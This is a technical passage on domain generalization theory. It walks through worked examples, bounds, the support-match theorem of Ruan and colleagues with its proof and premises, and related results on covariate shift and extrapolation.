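If the encoder keeps the height, the rule that fits the source is also right everywhere on the target. If it keeps the horizontal position, the rule that fits the source is "label 1 if $z < 0$", which is wrong everywhere on the target. (The risks printed in the paper contain slips: it gives the rule "label 1 if $z > 0$" a source risk of 0 for both coordinates, although with the horizontal position this rule is wrong everywhere on the source. The conclusion holds once they are corrected.)

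In this example, one of the only two candidate encoders is ideal. Johansson and colleagues conclude that even when an encoder exists that aligns the domains and allows perfect prediction, this does not guarantee that a method will find it. The developer also needs an assumption that rules out the other candidate.

### The term that nobody can measure

Methods that align domains often take their justification from a bound by Ben-David and colleagues. In the form that Johansson and colleagues give, every predictor $h$ in a family $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

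$$R_h^t \;\le\; R_h^s + d(p_s, p_t) + \lambda.$$

The distance $d$ compares how often two predictors disagree with each other on the two domains. It is the largest difference in the rate of disagreement that any pair in the family can produce:

$$d(p_s, p_t) = \max_{h, h' \in \mathcal{H}} \big| P_s(h \ne h') - P_t(h \ne h') \big|.$$

The last term is the lowest joint error, the smallest sum of source and target risk that one predictor in the family can reach:

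$$\lambda = \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \big( R_h^s + R_h^t \big).$$

To prove the bound, let $h^\circ$ be the predictor with the lowest joint error. Whenever $h$ is wrong on the target, either $h^\circ$ is wrong too or the two disagree, so $R_h^t \le R_{h^\circ}^t + P_t(h \ne h^\circ)$. The rate of disagreement on the target exceeds the rate on the source by at most $d$. On the source, the two predictors can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so that rate is at most $R_h^s + R_{h^\circ}^s$. Adding these three inequalities gives the bound.

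A developer can estimate the source risk from labelled source data and the distance from unlabelled inputs, but estimating $\lambda$ requires target labels. Domain-alignment methods therefore minimise the first two terms, usually with a weight on the distance. The next table gives each term for the four encoders when the family contains every possible predictor from the code.

| Encoder | Source risk | Distance $d$ | Sum of the two | Joint error $\lambda$ | Worst target risk |
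|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 0.10 | 1.0 | 1.10 | 0.2 | 0.90 |
| Constant | 0.42 | 0.0 | 0.42 | 1.0 | 0.58 |
| Crossed | 0.10 | 0.0 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| Object | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.10 |

The crossed encoder has the lowest sum, although it is one of the two worst on the target. The object encoder has a distance of 0.2 because 60% of the source pictures but only 40% of the target pictures show cats. The crossed encoder has a distance of 0 because its first code covers the 60% of photographs that show cats and the 60% of sketches that show dogs. Any positive weight on the distance therefore makes the crossed encoder look better than the object encoder. The bound still holds, but the crossed encoder's failure on the target appears only in $\lambda$.

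Johansson and colleagues prove that this can happen with any encoder. The predictors that use the code are a subset of those that use the raw input. Encoding therefore cannot increase the distance, which is a maximum over pairs of predictors, or decrease the joint error $\lambda$, which is a minimum over predictors. In the shifted-intervals example, $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1.

Zhao and colleagues replace $\lambda$ with a term that shows the cause of the failure more directly. Let $f_s(z)$ and $f_t(z)$ be the probabilities of label 1 given the code on the two domains. Their bound has the form

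$$R_h^t \le R_h^s + \tilde d(p_s, p_t) + \min\big\{\mathbb{E}_s|f_s - f_t|,\; \mathbb{E}_t|f_s - f_t|\big\},$$

where $\tilde d$ is a similar distance. For the crossed encoder the probability of "cat" differs by 0.8 at both codes, and the bound is $0.1 + 0 + 0.8 = 0.9$, exactly the target risk. For the constant encoder it is $0.42 + 0 + 0.16 = 0.58$, which is also exact. The new term is zero under covariate shift, but only if covariate shift holds for the codes. Like $\lambda$, it takes target labels to estimate. When the supports differ, it is also one of the averages that Chen and Xia showed to have no definite value.

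### Why supports and not whole distributions

If a set of codes occurs in both domains, a learner can find the best prediction for each code from the source alone, regardless of how often the code occurs in the target. Also requiring each code to be equally frequent in both domains can rule out the best encoders.

In the four-picture world, requiring every code to have the same probability on both domains rules out all the discriminative encoders. Only the constant and crossed encoders meet this condition. If an encoder separates cats from dogs, its code frequencies must differ between the domains because the frequency of cats does.

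Zhao and colleagues prove a general limit of this kind for problems with two labels, where the input determines the label. They measure the difference between two distributions by the Jensen–Shannon distance, $d_{JS}$, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no values in common. If the labels differ at least as much between domains as the codes do, then every predictor from the code satisfies

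$$R_h^s + R_h^t \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\big(d_{JS}(Y_s, Y_t) - d_{JS}(Z_s, Z_t)\big)^2.$$

Suppose the source has equal numbers of the two labels, and the target has 90% of one and 10% of the other. The squared Jensen–Shannon distance between these label distributions is about 0.147. If the codes have the same distribution on both domains, the joint error is at least half of that, or about 0.073. The same limit applies even with a separate encoder for each domain.

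The true minimum is much higher in this case. If the codes have the same distribution on both domains, a predictor gives the first answer with the same probability $q$ on both. Its error rate is at least $|0.5 - q|$ on the source and at least $|0.9 - q|$ on the target, and these add up to at least 0.4 for any $q$. Reducing the source risk to zero would therefore leave a target risk of at least 0.4.

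Both limits depend only on label proportions, so they don't account for failures with other causes. In the example of the shifted intervals, half of the inputs in each domain have label 1, so both limits are 0 even though the actual joint error is 1. Zhao and colleagues use the same example to point out that their bound is not the tightest possible.

Johansson and colleagues propose a measure that ignores differences in frequency wherever the source has enough data. For a threshold $\epsilon$, their support sufficiency divergence adds up the excess of target over source probability, but only at codes where the source probability is below $\epsilon$:

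$$d_{\text{supp}}^{\epsilon} = \sum_{z:\; p_s(z) < \epsilon,\; p_t(z) \ge p_s(z)} \big(p_t(z) - p_s(z)\big).$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the support measure is 1 for the identity encoder and 0 for the other three. The paper also gives an example with two pairs of distributions. In the first pair, the source covers the whole target, and in the second, a large part of the target lies outside the source. The maximum mean discrepancy, a common distance between distributions, is larger for the first pair, even though only that pair allows a learner to find the right predictions from the source. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the support measure is 0 for the first pair and 0.33 for the second.

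Their bound on the target risk combines this measure with importance weighting. If no loss exceeds $M$,

$$R_h^t \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_s\big[w(Z)\,\ell(Y, h(Z))\big] + M\, d_{\text{supp}}^{\epsilon} + \eta.$$

The weight $w(z)$ is $p_t(z)/p_s(z)$ where the source probability is at least $\epsilon$, and 1 elsewhere. The last term, $\eta$, is the average difference between the loss under target labels and the loss under source labels for the same codes. It is zero for an invertible encoder, and measuring it requires target labels.

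The three terms are 0.1, 0 and 0 for the object encoder, and 0.1, 0 and 0.8 for the crossed encoder, so the part that a developer can measure is 0.1 for both. Measuring supports instead of distributions removes the crossed encoder's advantage, but does not by itself give a reason to choose the object encoder.

The measure is also asymmetric. To transfer a predictor from one source to one target, it is enough for the source's support to contain the target's. Ruan and colleagues require equal supports because any of their domains may serve as the source.

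Equal supports may not be enough when data are limited. A code with a source probability of one in a million belongs to the support, but a sample of ten thousand labelled photographs will probably not contain it. The condition of Ruan and colleagues is enough in theory because their learner has access to the exact source risk. The threshold $\epsilon$ only partly solves this problem. A low threshold brings back the instability of importance weighting, while a high one counts more of the target as lacking support.

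### Tests with handwritten digits

Both 2019 papers tested these arguments on domain-adversarial training, in which one network learns to predict the domain from the code while the encoder learns to make that prediction fail. This pushes the codes towards the same distribution in every domain.

Johansson and colleagues used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, as the source, and MNIST with some of the ten digits removed as the target. The source always covered the target, so ordinary training on the source should have been enough. But with domain-adversarial training, the error on the target rose steadily as they removed more digits.

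They repeated the test with MNIST-M, which has the same digits over colour photographs. The source doesn't cover the target in this case. Alignment had helped a great deal in earlier work, where accuracy was above 55% after training on MNIST alone, above 80% after alignment with unlabelled target images, and above 95% with target labels. In the new test, domain-adversarial training helped when the mix of digits differed only a little between source and target, but its advantage over ordinary source training disappeared as the difference grew.

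To test whether the encoders had lost information about the digits, the researchers froze them and fitted new predictors with target labels. These predictors did almost as well as networks trained entirely on labelled target data. The codes had therefore kept the digits apart, and the failure came from reusing the source predictor on the target. Similarly, a predictor fitted to the crossed encoder's codes with target labels would have a risk of only 0.1.

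Zhao and colleagues tracked target accuracy during training on three datasets that contain the ten digits in different proportions: MNIST, USPS (scanned digits) and SVHN (photographed house numbers). In four pairings, target accuracy rose within the first ten iterations and then slowly declined, while source accuracy kept rising. Long training can hurt for other reasons, but the decline was stronger when they made the digit proportions differ more between source and target. In one of these tests, they removed 70% of the images of the digits 0 to 4 from MNIST and kept all of USPS as the target.

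### What happens as domains are added

Support match becomes a stronger requirement with each new domain, because the codes must cover the same set on every domain. But it need not reduce accuracy. If the shift preserves the Bayes predictor and the same set of best predictions occurs on every domain, a code that records only $f^*(x)$ meets both conditions for any number of domains.

Stricter kinds of invariance have no such protection. Many methods try to make the distribution of codes for each label the same on every domain, so that sketches labelled "cat" have the same mix of codes as photographs labelled "cat". This allows the proportions of the labels to differ. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, study what it costs as the set of domains grows. Their objective rewards information about the label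 and penalises information about the domain $D$ once the label is known:

$$I(Z; Y) - \lambda \sum_{i<j} I\big(Z; D \mid Y,\, D \in \{i,j\}\big).$$

Here $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty, not the joint error. Each term in the sum is zero exactly when domains $i$ and $j$ have the same distribution of codes for every label. A new domain adds nonnegative terms to the penalty, so the best value of the objective cannot rise. If the best encoder always satisfies the invariance exactly, the penalty is zero and the best value is just the information about the label, which therefore cannot increase as domains are added. The proof keeps the measure of label information fixed as domains are added, but in practice a new domain also changes the pooled data.

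Under covariate shift with noisy labels, this kind of invariance can rule out even the ideal code. The object encoder gives the code for "cat" to 93% of source pictures labelled "cat", but to only 86% of those in the target. The rest are dog pictures that annotators mislabelled, and they make up a larger share in the target because it has more dogs.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that predictive features are often common to some domains but not all. In their example, the label and the two input features each take the value +1 or −1. In domains 1 and 2, the first feature equals the label and the second is noise. In domains 3 and 4, the roles are reversed. They conclude that an encoder whose code distributions are the same on all four domains must suppress at least one of the useful features.

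The example depends less on invariance than on the best predictor changing between domains. Suppose the noise is a fair coin flip and the encoder outputs the sum of the two features. On every domain, this sum is 2 or 0 with equal probability given the label +1, and −2 or 0 with equal probability given the label −1. The code is therefore invariant, and it allows 75% accuracy. No predictor that sees only the two features can do better on the four domains together, because when the features disagree, the right answer depends on the domain. If the input also revealed which group of domains it came from, an encoder could output whichever feature equals the label there. That code would be invariant across all four domains and allow perfect prediction.

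The MESSI method is meant for domains that differ in this way. It has several small networks, called experts, and a router that sets each expert's weight for a given image. Training aligns two domains' codes for a class only to the extent that the same expert handles that class in both.

In a controlled test, the task was to classify rotated, coloured MNIST digits as low or high. The number of source domains increased from 3 to 17 while the total number of training images stayed fixed. Random label noise limited accuracy to about 75%. The comparison method, CORAL, aligns all domains by matching simple statistics of their codes.

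| Method | Best accuracy (%) | Accuracy with the most domains (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL, weakest penalty | 71.96 | 69.38 | 2.58 |
| CORAL, strongest penalty | 67.69 | 59.78 | 7.91 |
| MESSI | 75.31 | 73.45 | 1.86 |

Part of the drop in accuracy may come from spreading the same number of images over more varied domains, since accuracy also fell with the weakest penalty and with MESSI. The drop grew with each of the four increases in the penalty, which is better evidence against aligning everything.

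On PACS, the same network reached 89.1% accuracy without alignment, 87.1% with all domains aligned, and 87.0% with randomly chosen pairs aligned. Aligning only the pairs that the router selected gave 89.0%, about the same as without alignment. The full method reached 90.9%. It differs from the router-selected version only in two added penalties, which make the router choose experts decisively and use all of them about equally.

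## The guarantee: statement, proof and premises

Of the four encoders for the four pictures, only the object encoder kept the best predictions and used the same codes for photographs and sketches. It was also the only encoder for which every source risk minimiser did well on the target. Ruan and colleagues prove that these two facts are linked in general. Their proof needs a score for each encoder that does not depend on which predictor the learner later picks.

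### The IDG risk

That number is the idealized domain generalization risk, or IDG risk:

$$R_{\text{IDG}}[Y \mid Z] = \mathbb{E}_{D_s, D_t}\Big[\sup_{h \in \mathcal{H}^*_{D_s}} R_h^{D_t}\Big], \qquad \mathcal{H}^*_{D_s} = \arg\min_h R_h^{D_s}.$$

The set $\mathcal{H}^*_{D_s}$ contains every predictor from the code that minimizes the population risk (the exact expected loss) on the source. No learner can compute this risk, hence the word "idealized". Using the exact risk removes sampling error, so any loss that remains comes from the shift.

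The learner may pick any predictor in the set, and the supremum is the encoder's score under the worst pick. The expectation averages this score over random pairs of source and target domains. Every ordered pair must have positive probability, including pairs whose source and target are the same domain.

The four-picture world has four ordered pairs. The table gives the worst target risk for each under 0-1 loss, and the IDG risk if all four are equally likely.

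| Encoder | Photos to photos | Photos to sketches | Sketches to photos | Sketches to sketches | IDG risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Constant | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Crossed | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Object | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The three-way tie at 0.50 depends on the equal weights. If most pairs joined two different domains, the constant encoder would beat the identity encoder. The object encoder comes first under any positive weights.

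### The theorem

Under premises discussed below, an encoder has the lowest possible IDG risk if and only if it solves

$$\min_{p_{Z \mid X}} R[Y \mid Z] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \operatorname{supp}(p_{Z \mid d}) = \operatorname{supp}(p_Z) \text{ for every domain } d.$$

Such encoders exist, and their IDG risk equals the Bayes risk $R[Y \mid X]$. A learner with one of these encoders and a single labelled source domain therefore does as well on the target as one trained on raw target inputs with unlimited labels.

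Earlier bounds gave only sufficient conditions, such as equal code distributions, and some of those are impossible to meet. Ruan and colleagues show that their two conditions are also necessary. If an encoder fails either one, some learner performs worse than necessary on some pair of domains.

### The proof

Ruan and colleagues first show that no encoder can beat the Bayes risk. Write $R^d[Y \mid X]$ and $R^d[Y \mid Z]$ for the lowest risks on domain $d$ alone, from the raw input and from the code. For any source $d_s$ and target $d_t$,

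$$\sup_{h \in \mathcal{H}^*_{d_s}} R_h^{d_t} \;\ge\; R^{d_t}[Y \mid Z] \;\ge\; R^{d_t}[Y \mid X].$$

The first inequality holds because no predictor from the code can do better on a target than the best one for that target. The second is the data processing inequality applied to the target. The average of the right-hand side over pairs is $R[Y \mid X]$, because generalized covariate shift makes the single predictor $f^*$ optimal on every domain.

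**Existence.** Let $\Gamma^*$ be the set of all best predictions $f^*(x)$, which Ruan and colleagues call the Bayes image. Give each prediction in it a code of its own, and encode every input by the code of its best prediction:

$$Z^* = \phi(f^*(X)), \qquad \phi \text{ one-to-one}.$$

Undoing $\phi$ recovers $f^*(x)$ from the code, so $R[Y \mid Z^*] = R[Y \mid X]$. The codes that occur on domain $d$ are those of the best predictions that occur there, so if every domain has the same set of best predictions, every domain has the same set of codes. In the four-picture world, this construction gives the object encoder.

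**Sufficiency.** Take any encoder that meets both conditions. Since the constrained minimum is $R[Y \mid X]$, its code is discriminative, and all inputs with the same code $z$ have the same best prediction. Call it $\gamma_z$. On the source, the expected loss of answering $\gamma$ for code $z$ is an average over the source inputs with that code:

$$\mathbb{E}_{d_s}[\ell(Y,\gamma) \mid z] = \sum_x p_{d_s}(x \mid z)\; \mathbb{E}_{d_s}[\ell(Y,\gamma) \mid x].$$

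Under generalized covariate shift, $\gamma_z$ is the unique minimiser of each term, so it is also the unique minimiser of the average, whatever the weights. Every source risk minimiser must therefore predict $\gamma_z$ for every code $z$ that occurs on the source. Because the supports match, these are all the codes that occur on the target. The learner therefore predicts $f^*(x)$ for every target input, and the supremum is over predictors that agree on all target inputs.

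**Necessity.** Suppose an encoder has IDG risk $R[Y \mid X]$. Each source-target pair has positive weight and contributes at least $R^{d_t}[Y \mid X]$, so each must contribute exactly that amount. Now fix one source and one of its risk minimisers. This single predictor from the code reaches the Bayes risk on every target, so it matches the risk of $f^*$ on all domains, and the code is discriminative.

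Now suppose the supports differ, so that some code $z'$ occurs on one domain and not on another. Take the domain without $z'$ as the source and the other as the target. Start from any source risk minimiser that is optimal on the target and change only its prediction at $z'$. The altered predictor still minimises the source risk, because $z'$ never occurs on the source. On the target, its loss at $z'$ is strictly higher, because the best prediction there is unique. This source-target pair therefore contributes more than the Bayes risk, which contradicts the assumption.

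At the optimum, each pair of domains is at its own minimum, not just the average over pairs. This matters because a low average can in general include one pair with a very bad result.

### The premises

Ruan and colleagues write that all their assumptions should hold in practical settings. This is fair for some of the assumptions, but whether the others hold depends heavily on the loss.

The guarantee assumes that inputs, labels, codes and domains are discrete. Real images and codes look continuous, but the paper argues that computers are finite and that the claims should extend to typical continuous spaces with minor technical assumptions. This is correct, but it makes support match a weaker condition than it sounds. If camera noise can produce any array of pixels with some tiny probability, then every domain has the same support even before an encoder is trained.

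Each input must have a unique best prediction. Under 0-1 loss this excludes ties, which the paper acknowledges by calling the assumption only "mostly satisfied". A tie can cause errors even on inputs that do have a unique best prediction. Suppose a blurred picture is equally likely to be a cat or a dog, and an encoder gives it the same code as a clear photo that is 90% likely to be a cat. "Cat" is optimal for both, so the code is still discriminative. If the source contains only the blurred picture and the target only the clear one, the learner may answer "dog" for their shared code without increasing its source error, and will then be wrong on the target 90% of the time.

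There must also be at least as many possible codes as different best predictions. This requirement is weak when the predictions are class labels, but under log-loss they are label distributions, and there may be many different ones.

According to the paper, the condition that every ordered pair of domains has positive probability holds automatically if source and target are drawn independently from the same set of domains. The condition does not obviously fit a setting with one source and one target, but transfer in one direction requires only that the source's codes include all of the target's.

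Pooling several sources also loosens the support condition. The learner in the theorem trains on a single domain, while in domain generalization the learner usually trains on all the source domains together. In *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) analyse the second case. They assume that hidden causal factors determine the label and that the training domains together cover every value of these factors, even if no single domain does. They prove that a predictor that is optimal on all training domains is optimal everywhere if its encoder depends only on the causal factors. But they add that developers cannot verify such sufficient conditions with only a few training domains. Their analysis also assumes unlimited data from each domain.

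### When a best prediction is missing from one domain

The existence proof requires every domain to have the same set of best predictions, $\Gamma^*_d = \Gamma^*$ (a constant Bayes image). Ruan and colleagues defend this requirement with an extreme case. If each domain contained only one class, a learner trained on one domain could not learn to recognise the other classes.

For 0-1 loss, they describe the premise as meaning that all domains have the same label set, and call this trivial. The premise is slightly stronger than that, because each label must be the most probable one for some input in every domain. Suppose some scans at a hospital indicate a 90% chance of disease, but no scan at a screening clinic indicates more than 30%. Both sites have sick patients, but "sick" is never the best prediction at the clinic. A discriminative encoder must therefore give those hospital scans a code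 that no clinic scan has.

Log-loss is much more demanding, as a small change to the four pictures shows. Suppose the cat sketch is labelled "cat" with probability 0.8 instead of 0.9. Each picture still has one fixed label distribution, so covariate shift holds exactly. The best predictions under log-loss are now a 90% and a 10% chance of "cat" on the photographs, but 80% and 10% on the sketches. A discriminative encoder cannot give the cat sketch the same code as either photograph, because neither has the prediction 80%. The cat sketch therefore needs a code that never occurs on the source, so no encoder meets both conditions.

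Under 0-1 loss the best label for the cat sketch is still "cat", and the object encoder still meets both conditions. Only the Bayes risk on the sketches changes, from 0.10 to 0.14.

The object encoder is also a sensible choice under log-loss, although the theorem no longer covers it. A learner trained on photographs would predict 90% for the cat sketch, which costs

$$\mathrm{KL}(0.8 \,\|\, 0.9) = 0.8 \ln\tfrac{0.8}{0.9} + 0.2 \ln\tfrac{0.2}{0.1} \approx 0.044$$

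on 40% of the target, or about 0.018 overall. In the other direction the cost is about 0.022. An encoder that kept the cat sketch separate would be perfectly discriminative, but the learner could then assign the right label a probability of zero, and the loss would have no upper limit. Sacrificing a little discriminativeness for matching supports is clearly the better deal here.

In real data with uncertain labels, two domains would have exactly the same set of conditional probabilities only by coincidence. The premise is more plausible for image benchmarks that treat each picture's label as certain. The best prediction for each picture then gives its class probability 1, so all domains that contain every class have the same set.

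### Predictors with a restricted form

The necessity proof assumes that the learner can change its answer for one code without changing the others, which a linear classifier cannot do. Suppose the codes are numbers, the source has only −1 (dog) and 1 (cat), and the target has only −2 (dog) and 2 (cat). An unrestricted learner that is right on the source can still give any answers at −2 and 2. But if the learner must use a single threshold, every rule that is right on the source is also right on the target, even though the supports do not overlap. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that restricting the predictors would probably allow a weaker support condition. They fit linear classifiers to the codes, so the "only if" half of the theorem does not strictly apply to their own learner.

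Restrictions can also break the "if" half. Let the codes be −1, 0 and 1, with labels that are "cat", "dog" and "cat" with certainty. The codes have probabilities 50%, 40% and 10% on the source, and 10%, 40% and 50% on the target. The code is discriminative and the supports match, but no single threshold classifies all three codes correctly. The best threshold on the source answers "cat" at −1 and "dog" elsewhere, with an error rate of 10%. On the target, this rule has an error rate of 50%, while the best threshold has an error rate of 10%.

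How much a restriction helps outside the support depends on how tightly it ties predictions there to predictions inside. *Engression* (2023) measures this by the greatest possible difference, at distance $r$ from the support, between two functions that satisfy the restriction and agree on the support. If neither function can change faster than $L$ per unit of distance, each stays within $Lr$ of their common value at the nearest supported point, so they differ by at most $2Lr$. If the functions only have to be monotone, the difference has no limit, because either can jump just outside the support. For encoders, this suggests a graded version of the support condition, in which target codes close to source codes are nearly as good as shared ones if the predictors' rate of change is bounded in this way.

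In some function families, a function's values on the training support determine its values outside it. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (2020) gives two examples: linear combinations of fixed functions, if the training data vary enough to determine the coefficients, and functions that continue in a straight line beyond the support. More recent results are more general but less exact. The conditions in *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (2025) depend on how smoothly hidden factors generate the data and on how far outside the support the target lies. *Into the danger zone* (2026) proves convergence rates for extrapolation in very high dimensions, but its theoretical estimators need an estimate of the target's support.

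These results are less reassuring for classifiers. Many straight lines may separate the same training points perfectly but disagree elsewhere. Vuong and colleagues cite a proof that even a simple linear problem can be impossible to solve without overlap in the causal features. They also cite work finding that deep networks trained with gradients do not reproduce a broad range of nonlinear functions beyond the training range.

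### The rival result: maximum likelihood on source data alone

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation Is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2024) reaches a conclusion that seems to make special encoders unnecessary. It studies a learner who knows a family of models $f(y \mid x; \theta)$ with $m$ parameters. The family is well specified, meaning that one setting of the parameters, $\theta^*$, is exactly right on both domains. The learner computes the maximum likelihood estimate (ERM with log-loss) from $n$ labelled source examples, without correcting for the shift.

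Let $I_s$ and $I_t$ be the Fisher information matrices on the source and the target. They measure how sharply the expected log-loss on each domain rises as the parameters move away from $\theta^*$. Once $n$ is large enough, the excess target risk satisfies

$$R^t_{\hat\theta} - R^t_{\theta^*} \;\le\; c\,\frac{\operatorname{Tr}(I_t I_s^{-1})\,\log(m/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$, where $c$ is a constant. The inverse of $I_s$ describes how uncertain the estimate is, and $I_t$ how much each kind of error matters on the target. Ge and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For any method whatever, there is a true parameter for which the expected excess risk is at least $\operatorname{Tr}(I_t I_s^{-1})/(50n)$. Apart from constants and the logarithm, no method has a better worst case, which is what statisticians mean by minimax optimal.

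In their linear regression example, the source inputs are standard normal, and the target inputs have mean $\alpha$ and variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, so the trace is $\|\alpha\|^2 + \sigma^2 m$. With ten input dimensions ($m = 10$) and $\sigma = 1$, moving the mean by a distance of 10 raises the trace from 10 to 110, so achieving the same bound takes eleven times as many examples.

The logistic regression example goes further, because the source and target supports are practically disjoint. The source inputs lie on a sphere of radius $\sqrt{m}$, and the target inputs lie on the same sphere shifted by a distance $r$. The two spheres meet only in a set of probability zero, or not at all if $r > 2\sqrt{m}$, so importance weights do not exist. The excess risk still falls in proportion to $(m + r^2)/n$, again up to a logarithm. However, the bound applies only above a sample size proportional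 to $m^4(1 + r^6)$, which is 650,000 for $m = 10$ and $r = 2$ before constants and logarithms. Ge and colleagues admit that this threshold may not be tight.

The two theorems are compatible because they allow different sets of predictors. In a well-specified family of this kind, the source determines $\theta^*$, and $\theta^*$ determines the predictions everywhere, including where the source has no data. Ruan and colleagues allow every predictor, so the source does not determine predictions outside its support. In the four-picture example, an unrestricted learner needs a separate parameter for each picture, and photographs carry no information about the two parameters for sketches. $I_s$ then has zeros on its diagonal and no inverse, which the premises of Ge and colleagues rule out.

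With the object encoder, the learner needs only one parameter for each code. The trace is the sum over codes of the target probability divided by the source probability:

$$\operatorname{Tr}(I_t I_s^{-1}) = \sum_z \frac{p_t(z)}{p_s(z)} = \frac{0.4}{0.6} + \frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 2.17.$$

Without any shift it would be 2, so the change from photographs to sketches requires about 8% more data. In this example, the encoder provides the same link between domains that Ge and colleagues get from their parametric family.

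If the family does not contain the truth, plain maximum likelihood can fail even with unlimited data. In the example of the three codes with a single threshold, the best fit likewise depends on where the source has most of its examples, and weights of 0.2, 1 and 5 would lead the learner to the best rule for the target. Ge and colleagues prove that in some cases where the family does not contain the truth, the plain estimate converges to the wrong parameter while the importance-weighted one converges to the right one. Their guarantee for weighting assumes that the weights have an upper limit, so the source must again cover the target. They show that weighting is minimax optimal only for specially constructed cases. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves a lower bound for ERM that it describes as conceptually similar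 to Ge and colleagues' failure result.

Ge and colleagues argue that modern models are expressive enough to be approximately well specified, but the same expressiveness undermines their other premises. Their theory needs an invertible $I_s$, whereas a large network can usually change its predictions far from the training data without changing them on it. They leave removing such regularity conditions to future work, and *Optimal Algorithms in Linear Regression under Covariate Shift* (2025) describes their result as applying to the well-specified, low-dimensional setting. A linear classifier on a good frozen encoder is closer to that setting than a network trained from scratch.

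### Near misses

The theorem divides encoders into optimal and not optimal, and Ruan and colleagues leave approximately optimal ones to future work. Their proof does contain a formula for one kind of near miss. If the code is discriminative and a share $\rho$ of the target lies within the source's support, the worst target risk is

$$R^{d_t}[Y \mid Z] + (1-\rho)\,\sup_{h \in \mathcal{H}^*_{d_s}} \mathbb{E}_{d_t}\big[\ell(Y,h(Z)) - \ell(Y,h^*(Z)) \,\big|\, Z \text{ outside the source's support}\big],$$

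where $h^*$ is the best predictor. Suppose the object encoder gives 1% of the sketches a new code that never occurs on the photographs. Under 0-1 loss, the error rate on those sketches can rise from 0.1 to 0.9, so the target risk rises by at most $0.01 \times 0.8 = 0.008$. With any bounded loss, a small gap in the support does little harm.

Under log-loss, the learner may assign the true label a probability of zero, and the same 1% can then make the target risk infinite. A lower bound on the predicted probabilities prevents this. If every label must get a probability of at least one in a million, the target risk rises by at most about 0.12, which is still large next to a Bayes risk of 0.33.

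More source data would not reduce any of these figures. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) derives a threshold of this sort for predictors that may decline to answer. The predictor must answer at least a share $\beta$ of the target inputs, with an error rate of at most $\alpha$ among those it answers. If it never errs on supported inputs, the guarantee is possible only while the unsupported share of the target is at most

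$$1 - (1-\alpha)\beta,$$

whatever the sample size. A predictor that has to answer everything can tolerate an unsupported share of only $\alpha$. With permission to refuse 5% of inputs, it could tolerate 5% even with $\alpha = 0$, by refusing exactly the unsupported ones.

In another near miss, the supports match only because of a little noise. The encoder is the identity encoder, except that 1% of the time it replaces the code with one of the four chosen at random. All four codes therefore occur on both domains. The code is no longer perfectly discriminative, because a cat sometimes gets a dog's code, but the lowest average risk of one predictor rises only from 0.100 to 0.104.

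The encoder is nevertheless almost useless for transfer. When the code for the cat sketch or the dog sketch appears on the source, it comes from a random photograph, and 60% of the photographs show cats. The best source prediction for both codes is therefore "cat", which gives a target risk of about 0.58. With equal weights, the IDG risk is about 0.34, far above the Bayes risk of 0.10. An encoder can thus be far from optimal even when it satisfies one condition exactly and misses the other by only 0.004.

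Now suppose the noise swaps only codes that have the same best prediction. With probability $\epsilon$, the encoder gives a cat photo the cat sketch's code and a cat sketch the cat photo's code, and it does the same with the dogs. It loses no discriminativeness. The supports also match, so by the theorem the IDG risk is 0.1 for any positive $\epsilon$.

Here the difficulty comes entirely from having a finite sample. The code for the cat sketch appears in a fraction $0.6\epsilon$ of the photographs. If $\epsilon$ is one in a million, the learner needs about five million photographs for a 95% chance of seeing it even once. The trace in the bound of Ge and colleagues is also large, at about 215 for $\epsilon = 0.01$, roughly a hundred times its value for the object encoder. Any measure that depends only on the supports is zero in all these cases. One example is the symmetric support difference,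 which Tong, Garipov and colleagues (2022) designed in *Adversarial Support Alignment* to measure mismatch without requiring equal densities.

A learner who only comes close to the lowest source risk meets the same ratio. If each code has the same label distribution on both domains, then

$$R_h^t - R_{h^*}^t \;\le\; \max_z \frac{p_t(z)}{p_s(z)}\,\big(R_h^s - R_{h^*}^s\big).$$

With the object encoder, the excess risk on the target is at most 1.5 times the excess risk on the source. When the noise exchanges codes with $\epsilon = 0.01$, this factor is about 150.

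### How much data the guarantee takes

For continuous inputs, Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, measure how thinly the source covers the target. Their transfer exponent is the smallest $\gamma$ for which

$$P_s(B(x,r)) \;\ge\; C\, r^{\gamma}\, P_t(B(x,r))$$

holds around essentially every target point $x$, where $B(x,r)$ is the ball of radius $r$ around it, $r$ is a fraction of the size of the space, and $C$ is a positive constant. With $\gamma = 0$, the source has at least a fixed fraction of the target's probability in every neighbourhood. With a larger $\gamma$, its share vanishes as the neighbourhood shrinks.

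In one example, the target is uniform between −1 and 1, and the source has the same support but a density proportional to $|x|^\gamma$. For $\gamma = 2$, the interval from −0.1 to 0.1 holds 10% of the target and only 0.1% of the source. If the source density falls towards zero as fast as $\exp(-1/|x|)$, the exponent is infinite, as it is for disjoint supports. Source labels then barely improve the best achievable rate, even though the two supports are identical. The lower bounds behind this result hold even for a learner who knows both input distributions exactly.

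Kpotufe and Martinet's result is pessimistic because they assume only that label probabilities vary smoothly with the input. Two normal distributions with well-separated means also have an infinite exponent. In Ge and colleagues' linear regression, the same kind of shift adds only $\|\alpha\|^2$ to the trace.

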